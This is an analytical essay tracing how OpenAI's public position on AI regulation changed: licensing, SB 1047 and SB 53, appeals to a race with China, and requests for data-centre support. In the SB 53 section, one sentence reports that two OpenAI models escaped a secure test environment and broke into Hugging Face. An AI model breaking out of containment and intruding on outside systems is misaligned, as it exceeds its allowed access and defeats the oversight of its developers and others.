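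Altman replied that regulation should cover only frontier work. At the May hearing, he had said that there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" because few companies could afford to train frontier models, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*. In Taipei in September, he complained that people in his industry "bash regulation a lot" and said that OpenAI had been calling for regulation, "but only of the most powerful systems", according to NDTV's *I Also Worry*.

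He was still giving this answer more than a year later. After the 2024 election, the journalist Bari Weiss asked him about startups that accused OpenAI of building barriers against them, and he said that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". He also rejected Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had planned to let only a few large companies build AI, and called regulation that reduces competition "a very bad thing", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

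Altman offered the exemption for small developers five months before Ng and LeCun spoke out, so it cannot have been a concession to them. He may have anticipated their objection, since the Google memo had already made open-source competition a subject of debate, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

### What policy experts feared in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study with links to the RAND Corporation, a research institute, gives an outside view of the accusation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, about three months after the October dispute. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the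 public should want from AI regulation, what the industry wanted and how it pursued its aims. They also showed each interviewee a list of possible channels of influence, then sorted the answers into categories.

Interviewees most often pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

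Most of them worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, which was almost the opposite of Andreessen's fear. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One, a think-tank executive, said that AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to keep out competitors, because they hadn't yet sold their products successfully. Another, an economist, thought that the argument about barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. At that price, the cost of computing has already excluded the small firms that a licence might exclude.

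One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested a subtler motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. This fits Altman's 2023 proposal fairly well, because he asked for testing before release and OpenAI was already testing its models. But a company that believed in its own safety practices would ask for the same thing.

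Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. If OpenAI was one of them, its public statements changed more than its aims did. The study does not establish whether it was, and its small interview sample included nobody who could describe a developer's reasoning from the inside.

### Did the accusation make licensing embarrassing?

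If the accusation made calls for licences too embarrassing to repeat, support for licensing should have weakened after May 2023 and especially after October.

The best evidence comes from a summit of chief executives in San Francisco on 16 November 2023, within weeks of LeCun's post. O'Sullivan reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Altman raised the accusation himself, saying the industry's real concern was how to get "thoughtful guardrails" on frontier models without "turning it into regulatory capture" and stopping open-source models. He added that AI did not need heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations", though the world might later want "some collective global supervision" of far more powerful systems. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Altman's summary of his message, that AI would become powerful and frightening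 and that governments must "regulate it later". Altman called this message a "very difficult needle to thread".

These remarks show that the accusation was on his mind and made his case harder to argue. They also show some retreat from his request for a licensing agency, since in the remarks that reporters quoted he spoke only of supervision at some later point. The retreat was smaller than it looks, because he had also meant the licences for later models, and this time he was speaking to business leaders.

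The timing does not let us separate the accusation's effect from that of other events either. On 30 October, in the same week as the argument between Ng, LeCun and Hinton, Biden signed the executive order that required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. Altman may have pressed less for oversight because the government had just introduced some. OpenAI's board dismissed him the day after the summit, so his statements over the following weeks are poor evidence about anything except that crisis.

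The accusation may also have had too little effect to explain the change. It had appeared in The Economist and in Andreessen's widely read essay by June 2023, yet in September Altman was still defending regulation and saying that he worried about too little of it. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not seem much concerned that licences would limit competition, and they were the sort of people whose opinion might have mattered to a company seeking influence in Washington. Embarrassment may well be part of why Altman had stopped asking for licensing by July 2024. But it does not explain his "disastrous" answer in May 2025 well, because the accusation had peaked a year and a half earlier and he could have returned to his old reply about the frontier.

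### A coalition that gained power later

The accusation could also have worked by uniting groups that opposed licensing for different reasons. Venture capitalists wanted startups to compete freely, open-source developers wanted to publish their models, and Meta wanted others to use Llama. The accusation gave them a common argument and let them present themselves as defenders of small firms. Andreessen and other investors had already signed a statement in support of Llama 2, the open model Meta released in July 2023.

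In *The Precautionary Empire*, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) refers to Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers and writes that this is "exactly why we built our policy and political program". The firm wrote this after the event and has an obvious interest in tracing its lobbying to a principle, but the dates are consistent with its claim. Later in 2023, its co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that the firm would give money to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

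This explanation fits the events of 2025 better than embarrassment does because it allows for a long delay, since donations can't change who holds office until there is an election. In 2023 Andreessen had warned of a cartel of companies like OpenAI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) report in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that by 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were both backing a new political fund to promote "industry-friendly policies".

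The coalition's influence through the new administration cannot explain Altman's July 2024 essay, which came before that administration existed. He might have foreseen this influence, but nothing in his promise at the time to work with whoever won the election suggests that he did. The coalition seems to have strengthened the later change more than it started it, and how much it added depends on what it achieved in the 2024 election.

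### Why China?

An accusation of self-interest gives a company no obvious reason to bring up China. The company could answer by dropping its request for licences, raising the threshold or letting independent experts write the criteria.

Andreessen's essay has a separate section on China, where he says "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China, and not the United States and the West, will dominate the technology. He proposes letting big companies, startups and open-source developers all build as fast as they can, without allowing the big companies to achieve regulatory capture. He borrows a phrase from Ronald Reagan to state the aim, "We win, they lose." Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor* that he was still warning of Chinese world domination in July. Anyone who accepted the whole essay had an argument against licensing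 and an argument for racing China, a year before Altman made the contest with authoritarian states OpenAI's main theme.

The China argument was attractive to the companies Andreessen was attacking because it shifts attention from who profits to which country wins, which makes a large American company look like an asset. OpenAI's size, which made it look like a future cartel member in 2023, could then make it look like a national champion. Altman has not said that he adopted the argument for this reason, so this account of his motive is a guess.

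China also came up in other arguments in the same dispute. LeCun warned that regulating open-source AI would leave a handful of American and Chinese companies in control of AI, which is an argument about concentrated power rather than an American victory. The race with China can also be used as an argument against open models, since Chinese developers can download them as easily as anyone else, so someone who wanted only to defend open source would have had reason to be careful about raising it.

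AI companies were already using the argument in private lobbying by early 2024, after Andreessen had published his essay but several months before Altman published his. Wei and colleagues report that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulating general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China. They rely on one interview with grantmakers at a foundation and one news report, and they do not say which companies made the claim.

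Birhane and colleagues looked for methods of regulatory capture in 100 news articles, 25 that researchers had collected and 75 from Reuters, published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of what they classify as such methods. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, at 15 per cent, and then "national interest", which includes talk of an AI race. The classification involves a good deal of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture took place or what caused it.

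Birhane and colleagues apply the term "capture" to companies that resist rules, whereas Andreessen used it in 2023 against companies that asked for them. Academic theory supports both uses because it covers any policy that industry influence turns against the public interest. A company that gave up licensing and began to talk about China therefore faced the second accusation instead of the first. Critics also continued to make the first accusation, against Anthropic in 2025 and against several executives who called for a slower pace in 2026.

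## California's SB 1047 and the response to concrete rules

In 2023 Altman and his critics argued about a licence that nobody had drafted. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Companies that had asked for regulation in general now had to respond to a specific bill. The fight over it may have turned them against oversight, or their support for regulation may always have depended on there being no binding text.

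### What the bill would have required

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or likely to perform as well as those that were. Before training such a model, a developer would have to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model could help someone cause, for example, mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would certify its finding under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

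Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it, so this came close to requiring them to swear to a prediction. But the bill excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them promptly and stopped running the model. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it took precautions, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), dropped both the determination and the Frontier Model Division.

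| | March 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus large modifications of such models costing over $10 million |
| Before training | Positive safety determination, or a set of safeguards | Cybersecurity and a written safety plan with a testing procedure |
| Ability to shut the model down | Only without a positive determination | For every covered model the developer controls |
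| Outside audits | No fixed schedule | Every year from 2026 |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, to issue standards and review certificates | Board of Frontier Models, to approve updated thresholds |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of development costs, excluding labour | 10% of computing costs, if the violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety |

The March bill would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of $80 million, but the final bill would not have. If the computing had cost $200 million, the final bill would have applied, and a violation that killed or injured someone could have brought a fine of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation, in addition to any damages. Some amendments were stricter on developers, including the yearly audit and the wider shutdown rule, which replaced weaker provisions.

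Both versions barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of grave harm, but they left that judgment to the developer and required no license from the state. In this respect SB 1047 was less strict than what Altman had called for in May 2023. Like his proposal, it included a threshold that spared small developers, tests for dangerous abilities and independent audits. The differences that might have worried OpenAI were the fines and enforcement by a state.

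The bill moved quickly. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, it was introduced on 7 February and passed the state Senate on 21 May. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, the Senate approved the amended text the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

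Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and so might give the public a false sense of security. He did not accept that California should leave the subject to Washington, and he replied "I disagree" to those who said the state had no role in regulating AI's national-security implications. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, reprints much of his message, and those passages do not mention China.

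### What the companies wrote

Industry associations had opposed the bill by April 2024. Meta followed in June with a five-page letter from Rob Sherman, one of its policy executives. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaints that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers. The complaint about standards had some merit, because the science of testing for dangerous abilities was still new. Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, which does not describe them.

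Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case against the bill in a 14-page letter of 2 August. It argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups for long, since several companies in its portfolio had already raised more than that to train models. It also objected to the threat of perjury, the lack of a cost threshold for modified models, and a shutdown rule that seemed to cover models outside the developer's control. The final text at least partly met the last three objections.

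The firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". As evidence, it cited a *New York Times* article published on 25 July, the same day as Altman's essay on democratic and authoritarian AI. The firm also warned that developers might leave California for other states or countries, including China.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent their letters on 21 August, after an Assembly committee had agreed to narrow the bill. Because the companies were judging the same bill at the same stage, their letters make a better comparison than most pairs of statements in this history.

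OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. He argued first from national security, saying that federal agencies understood chemical, biological and nuclear risks and that states would compete with them for the few people with the necessary expertise. On competitiveness, he argued that a single set of federal rules would help America keep its advantage "against countries like China", while SB 1047 might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He cited Altman's essay in support. He thought states could deal with narrower problems, such as deepfakes, and mentioned in passing that they could help build data centres and power plants.

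Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. This was nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a state board, but he did not dispute the thresholds, the audits or the shutdown rule, and he asked for no amendments. Wiener also called the warning that companies would leave a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer had read the bill differently and found nothing in it that tied its duties to doing business in California, but because the bill was vetoed, no court had to settle the question.

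Anthropic had been more critical several weeks before its August letter, when it offered to support the bill in return for a list of changes. *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, published by the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, gives some of them. Legislators accepted Anthropic's requests to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury and limit fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They rejected others, such as deleting the requirement that computing providers check the identity of customers who rent enough capacity to train a covered model.

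In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. The main benefit it saw was that developers would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, since nothing then stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It still worried that the state might use the audits, or its power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, to impose rigid rules. Anthropic partly agreed with OpenAI about federal regulation, the issue that had decided OpenAI's position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, but he feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur in the necessary window of time". He thought that serious misuse might become possible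 within one to three years. The letter does not mention China.

### Whether the fight caused the change

Wiener introduced the bill more than five months before Altman's essay of 25 July, early enough for it to have been a trigger. OpenAI knew about the bill, because in his August letter Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for their engagement with the company "over the last several months".

However, OpenAI's first known public criticism of the bill is that same letter, which came 27 days after the essay. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported the letter the same day and described OpenAI as joining "a chorus" of recent critics. Other companies had criticized the bill earlier. Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) reported on 15 July that companies and AI leaders who had previously called for regulation were resisting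 it. On 12 August, a headline in The Markup (2024) described Silicon Valley as "trying so hard to kill" the bill. OpenAI may have objected in private during those months, but what it told Wiener's staff is not public.

Altman's essay did not mention SB 1047, and none of his four demands would have stopped California from passing it. He also left out the argument that Kwon later relied on most, that frontier models are a federal matter. These choices would be odd if he wrote the essay to help defeat the bill. The essay's influence on Kwon's letter is easier to trace than the bill's influence on the essay.

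Other parts of the change began before the bill existed. By November 2023, Altman was already putting regulation off until "later". Wei and colleagues were hearing about the arms-race argument in lobbying at about the time Wiener introduced the bill. The argument was already in regular use by then, so the bill is unlikely to have prompted it.

The comparison with Anthropic also counts against a simple version of the claim. SB 1047 would have imposed the same duties on both companies, yet Anthropic moved towards the bill as the final vote approached. A burdensome bill was therefore not enough to make a developer oppose oversight or talk about China. The talk of a race also did not subside after the veto, though other states were by then considering their own AI bills.

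The fight over SB 1047 gave opponents a reason to connect China with a particular vote. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In about early July, From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, mentioned an opposition site by the firm. If this was the same site, and the line about China was there from the start, the bill's opponents were using the argument in public before Altman published his essay.

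Democrats, who then held the White House, helped make a milder form of the argument respectable. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that SB 1047 could harm "U.S. competitiveness in AI", in a letter that the committee's Democrats published. Two weeks later, Kwon quoted her letter and cited Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, when he opposed the bill on the same grounds for OpenAI.

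SB 1047 seems to have amplified the talk of a race more than it triggered it. The bill matters more for the third part of the change, requests to be spared particular rules, because it gave OpenAI its first prominent occasion to oppose an American AI bill. OpenAI had tried to soften binding rules before, however.

### Regulation in general and a given bill

A company that supports regulation in general commits to very little until someone specifies which models a law covers, what developers must do, who enforces it and what the penalties are. The company may then have an honest objection to any of these. A less charitable reading is that supporting regulation benefited the company only while there were no rules to comply with.

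The earliest evidence for that reading comes from Europe. In June 2022, OpenAI staff met European Commission officials to discuss the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, according to documents that *TIME* obtained from the Commission under freedom-of-information rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The staff worried that the law would classify general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would subject them to strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

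OpenAI followed this in September with a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people might mistake for human work. It also wanted to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and sought exemptions for minor uses, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

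The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties that included risk assessments. Perrigo concluded that OpenAI's lobbying seemed to have succeeded. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same result, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI contributed.

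An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had described its approach to safety and commented on the draft "at the request of policymakers". The spokesperson added that the draft had since changed substantially and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of making AI safe. The company also said it had favoured the separate category for foundation models. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the campaign group Access Now, was unimpressed by the white paper and summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

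OpenAI was trying to narrow a proposed binding European law at least eight months before Altman called for AI licensing in the US Senate. His threat in May 2023 to leave Europe over the same law, which he soon withdrew, continued that dispute. OpenAI was therefore already resisting particular rules in one place while calling for oversight in another, so the resistance did not replace the call for oversight.

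This doesn't prove that the call was insincere. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license, and a company can consistently oppose strict duties for weaker models while proposing them for stronger ones. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the call because the bill covered only very expensive models. Kwon argued that the rules should be federal and named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would back the government's AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would pay for education in AI. None of these purposes requires a developer to test a model or submit to an audit. Altman was also wary of federal rules when senators asked him about them in May 2025.

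A company that objects to a bill, rather than to being regulated, should be able to say what would change its mind. Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted to SB 1047, and its position shifted when legislators adopted many of them. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill and then gave it only lukewarm support. But its support grew as a binding law became more likely, whereas a company opposed to regulation itself would be expected to become less supportive. OpenAI offered no such list, so its position on the bill fits opposition to regulation better.

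### SB 53, a lighter bill

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose a better approach. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53, which had no shutdown rule and did not forbid the release of dangerous models. The bill required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of frontier models also had to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

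Anthropic supported SB 53 and was the only leading frontier developer named on the official list of supporters and opponents. It repeated that federal rules would be better but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that the bill would turn practices that it and its main rivals already followed into legal duties, so no company could gain a competitive advantage by abandoning them. This resembles the motive that a former congressional staffer had suggested to Wei and colleagues, though Anthropic stated it openly. Several trade associations opposed the bill outright, while others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators made further changes.

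In the letter *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), instead asked Newsom on 11 August to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice on AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter does not name SB 53. Lehane argued that federal experts could carry out tests that no state could, some of which needed access to sensitive information. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code after lobbying to weaken it. PYMNTS linked the new approach to the failure of an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. The final bill allowed a state office to accept federal rules in place of its own if they were at least as strict, but did not extend this to the European code.

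Lehane brought up China in one paragraph, writing that companies in the "communist-led People's Republic of China" would probably ignore state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. OpenAI (2025) put the same comparison near the top of its public announcement of the letter. Anthropic did not mention China in the support letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies mentioned DeepSeek, but only to argue that small companies could build risky models and that the law should cover them too.

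OpenAI's language about China grew stronger between its letters on SB 1047 and SB 53, even though SB 53 was a much lighter bill. Kwon's letter on SB 1047 referred to "countries like China", while Lehane's on SB 53 invoked a communist rival and the Space Race. If the burden of regulation had driven this language, the lighter bill should have prompted less of it. Two letters by different people are thin evidence, but they suggest that something besides the bill's burden had changed in the year between them. The audience also mattered. OpenAI's March 2025 filing for the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, according to Transformer.

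A year later OpenAI asked for a stricter version of the same law. In August 2026 it urged California to make companies monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The previous month two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom that month in support of a bill to protect children who use companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). These requests show that OpenAI does not oppose every binding rule, so the strongest form of the less charitable reading is wrong.

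The request drew the same accusation as in 2023. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could give established companies a regulatory "moat", though he thought the protections might also be necessary. Lehane had made a similar point about costs in his letter the year before, asking Newsom to spare startups from rules that larger companies were "in a better position to bear".

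## The need for capital and data centres

OpenAI's need for money and electricity grew between its two letters on California's bills, as did its talk of China. By November 2025, according to Storyboard18, the company had committed $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, with revenue of about $20 billion a year. By then it was asking the federal government for help with nearly everything a data centre requires.

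### What investors could not supply

In 2024 OpenAI was planning data centres that would each use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors. Investors can pay for the chips and the buildings, but new power lines need government approval.

OpenAI described the obstacles most fully in autumn 2024, in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth*, a reply to questions from a Commerce Department agency. It wrote that builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years, but a transmission line can take ten years or more, partly because of disputes over which electricity customers should pay for it. Data centres also need permits from several levels of government, as well as transformers, cooling systems and memory chips that are often in short supply. OpenAI added that cost is a bigger barrier for a newcomer than for the "hyperscalers",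 the giant cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The contest with China gives the government a reason to help AI companies get power, permits and equipment. OpenAI compared the 429 GW of generating capacity that China added in 2024 with America's 51 GW, and proposed a national target of 100 GW a year. Its March 2025 filing for the Trump administration's AI plan, signed by Lehane (2025), suggested excusing power plants for AI from some environmental reviews through "a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership". Lehane also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put orders it considers necessary for national defence ahead of others, so that data centres would get their turbines and transformers sooner.

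In May 2025, OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada submitted a filing to the Energy Department about building on federal sites (Park, 2025). OpenAI wanted at least 300 buildable acres, with water, transport and fast approval for large power plants. Park linked these requests to the Chinese Communist Party's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Loan support is harder to justify to taxpayers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer wants to build a $100 billion data centre. Lenders will lend $70 billion at 9 per cent interest, so the developer pays $6.3 billion a year in interest and must find the other $30 billion itself. If the government guarantees the debt, lenders might lend $90 billion at 6 per cent. The developer then pays $5.4 billion a year and has to find only $10 billion. But the public covers the lenders' losses if the project fails,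 while shareholders keep the profits if it succeeds. By claiming that the data centre will help the country defeat a rival, the developer can argue that the public gets something in return for that risk.

Warnings of danger support these requests less well. An official who hears that a technology might cause a catastrophe has a reason to attach conditions or delay a permit. A lender has to consider whether the government will let the borrower use what it builds, and a licensing regime of the kind Altman proposed in 2023 would make that less certain. Still, danger can sometimes support a request for public money, because someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons may want America to build it first. OpenAI listed the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, among the American infrastructure projects it wanted the country to imitate.

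### The growth in spending

The figures below come from the annual reports of the four largest spenders, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft (year to June) | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Total | 141 | 219 | 359 |

The companies' figures do not all cover the same spending. Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery equipment as well as data centres. Meta's includes principal repayments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like loans. Microsoft's excludes these leases. Including them, it spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying in January 2025 that he was "good for my $80 billion", which referred to the company's plans for AI data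 centres that year. The totals are therefore rough, but they rose by more than half in both 2024 and 2025.

Spending kept rising through 2026. In their results for the end of 2025, Amazon forecast capital expenditure of about $200 billion for 2026, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The low ends of these forecasts add up to about $490 billion, compared with the $294 billion that the three companies spent in 2025.

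OpenAI's $1.4 trillion covers commitments that Altman said would run over eight years, and much of it is money that OpenAI has promised to other companies for computing. Some of those companies are in the table, so adding OpenAI's commitments to their capital expenditure would count some data centres twice. The four companies in the table could draw on large profits from advertising, software, shopping or cloud computing, whereas OpenAI had promised to spend about seventy times its annual revenue.

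### From chip factories to Stargate

Altman's first large infrastructure project was to build a network of chip factories. Fortune (2024) reported that he was trying to raise billions of dollars for it in January 2024. The following month, Daniel (2024) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that he wanted up to $7 trillion and was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

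Altman needed permission from Washington more than he needed money. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral, he told some potential investors that he couldn't go ahead with the project without American approval, and he met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Money from the Gulf might set off a national-security review, because officials worried about the ties of Emirati funds to China. Lawmakers were especially concerned about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that might invest. The government had also extended its controls on chip exports to much of the Middle East, for fear that Chinese firms would get the chips there. OpenAI's statement to Bloomberg mentioned "national priorities" but not China, which at this point was an argument that others might use against the project.

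In July, Altman cited the contest with China as a reason to build data centres and power plants in his essay on democratic and authoritarian AI. The September proposal to the White House turned that general demand into a plan. On 12 September, Altman, Amodei, Huang, Smith and executives from Alphabet, Amazon and Meta met senior officials there. The White House (2024) announced a task force on data centres, help for the authorities that handle permits, and a team at the Energy Department to guide developers towards loans, grants and tax credits. In a statement that day, OpenAI promised jobs and pointed to similar investments by China, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

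After the meeting, OpenAI gave officials a document arguing for 5 GW data centres, which it later published as *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024). OpenAI estimated that each one would cost $100 billion, hold 2 million AI chips and earn $40 billion a year. The company asked for policies that would attract investment and speed up construction, but was vague about which ones. A full page of the document described China's new nuclear reactors, computing hubs and projects abroad. According to Government Technology's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Massive Data Center Buildout*, Joe Dominguez, the head of the power company Constellation Energy, did not think a site this size was feasible, and said one certainly could not be built in time to help national security.

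The document's main argument about China is weak. OpenAI wrote that $175 billion in global infrastructure funds was waiting to be invested, and that whatever did not go to American-backed projects would go to Chinese-backed ones. According to a footnote, the sum covers funds for energy, telecommunications and utilities, so their managers could also invest in projects unrelated to AI, such as a wind farm in Spain. OpenAI gave no evidence that any of them was choosing between America and China, but it repeated the claim in its filing to the Commerce Department and in later proposals.

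On 13 November 2024, eight days after the presidential election, OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure blueprint with more specific requests. The company asked for "AI economic zones" with faster permits, a law to expand power lines and pipelines on the scale of the 1956 highways act, and more small nuclear reactors, drawing on the Navy's experience. It also proposed "government backstops", under which the government could promise to buy energy from new projects or reduce lenders' risk in other ways. The blueprint mentions China throughout, and Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitches AI economic zones for data center permitting* reports that Lehane repeatedly presented the plan as a defence against China.

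The blueprint also proposed an alliance to build AI infrastructure and compete with China's alliances. The UAE and other Gulf states might eventually join. Gulf money had looked like a possible channel for Chinese influence in February, but nine months later OpenAI was presenting a partnership with the Gulf as a way to hold China back.

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, OpenAI published a broader economic blueprint that again asked for infrastructure investment to stay ahead of China, as GZERO Media reported. On 21 January, Altman stood beside the new president at the White House as OpenAI announced Stargate. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said the new company would invest $500 billion in American data centres for OpenAI over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The first investors were the Japanese firm SoftBank, the software company Oracle,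 the Emirati fund MGX and OpenAI itself.

The Stargate announcement contained no request to the government and did not mention China, though it promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security. The project had already been in the news the previous March, as a possible partnership with Microsoft, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. It was therefore not a response to DeepSeek's R1, which came out only the day before the announcement. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI chose the administration's second day to benefit from the publicity.

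### The dispute over guarantees and tax credits

OpenAI's requests for financial help became more explicit during 2025. In the March filing, Lehane supported tax credits, loans and government promises to buy computing power, and warned that otherwise investment would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). Park went further in the May filing and asked for low-interest loans, purchase guarantees and a special loan facility for AI supercomputers to help "newer entrants" to the business.

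In September OpenAI published a second infrastructure blueprint, *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), which opens with China's 429 GW. The following month Lehane (2025) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, about closing this "electron gap". He asked the administration to work with Congress on extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts of the power grid. The credit was worth 35 per cent of an investment (SiliconANGLE, 2025), or $35 billion if the full cost of one of OpenAI's $100 billion data centres had qualified. Under the heading "Counter the PRC [People's Republic of China] by de-risking US manufacturing expansion", Lehane also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of transformers, cables and other components.

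Few people outside the industry paid attention to these requests until 5 November, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that the government might "backstop" the company's borrowing. She said a federal guarantee would make loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity, which government and business must build together.

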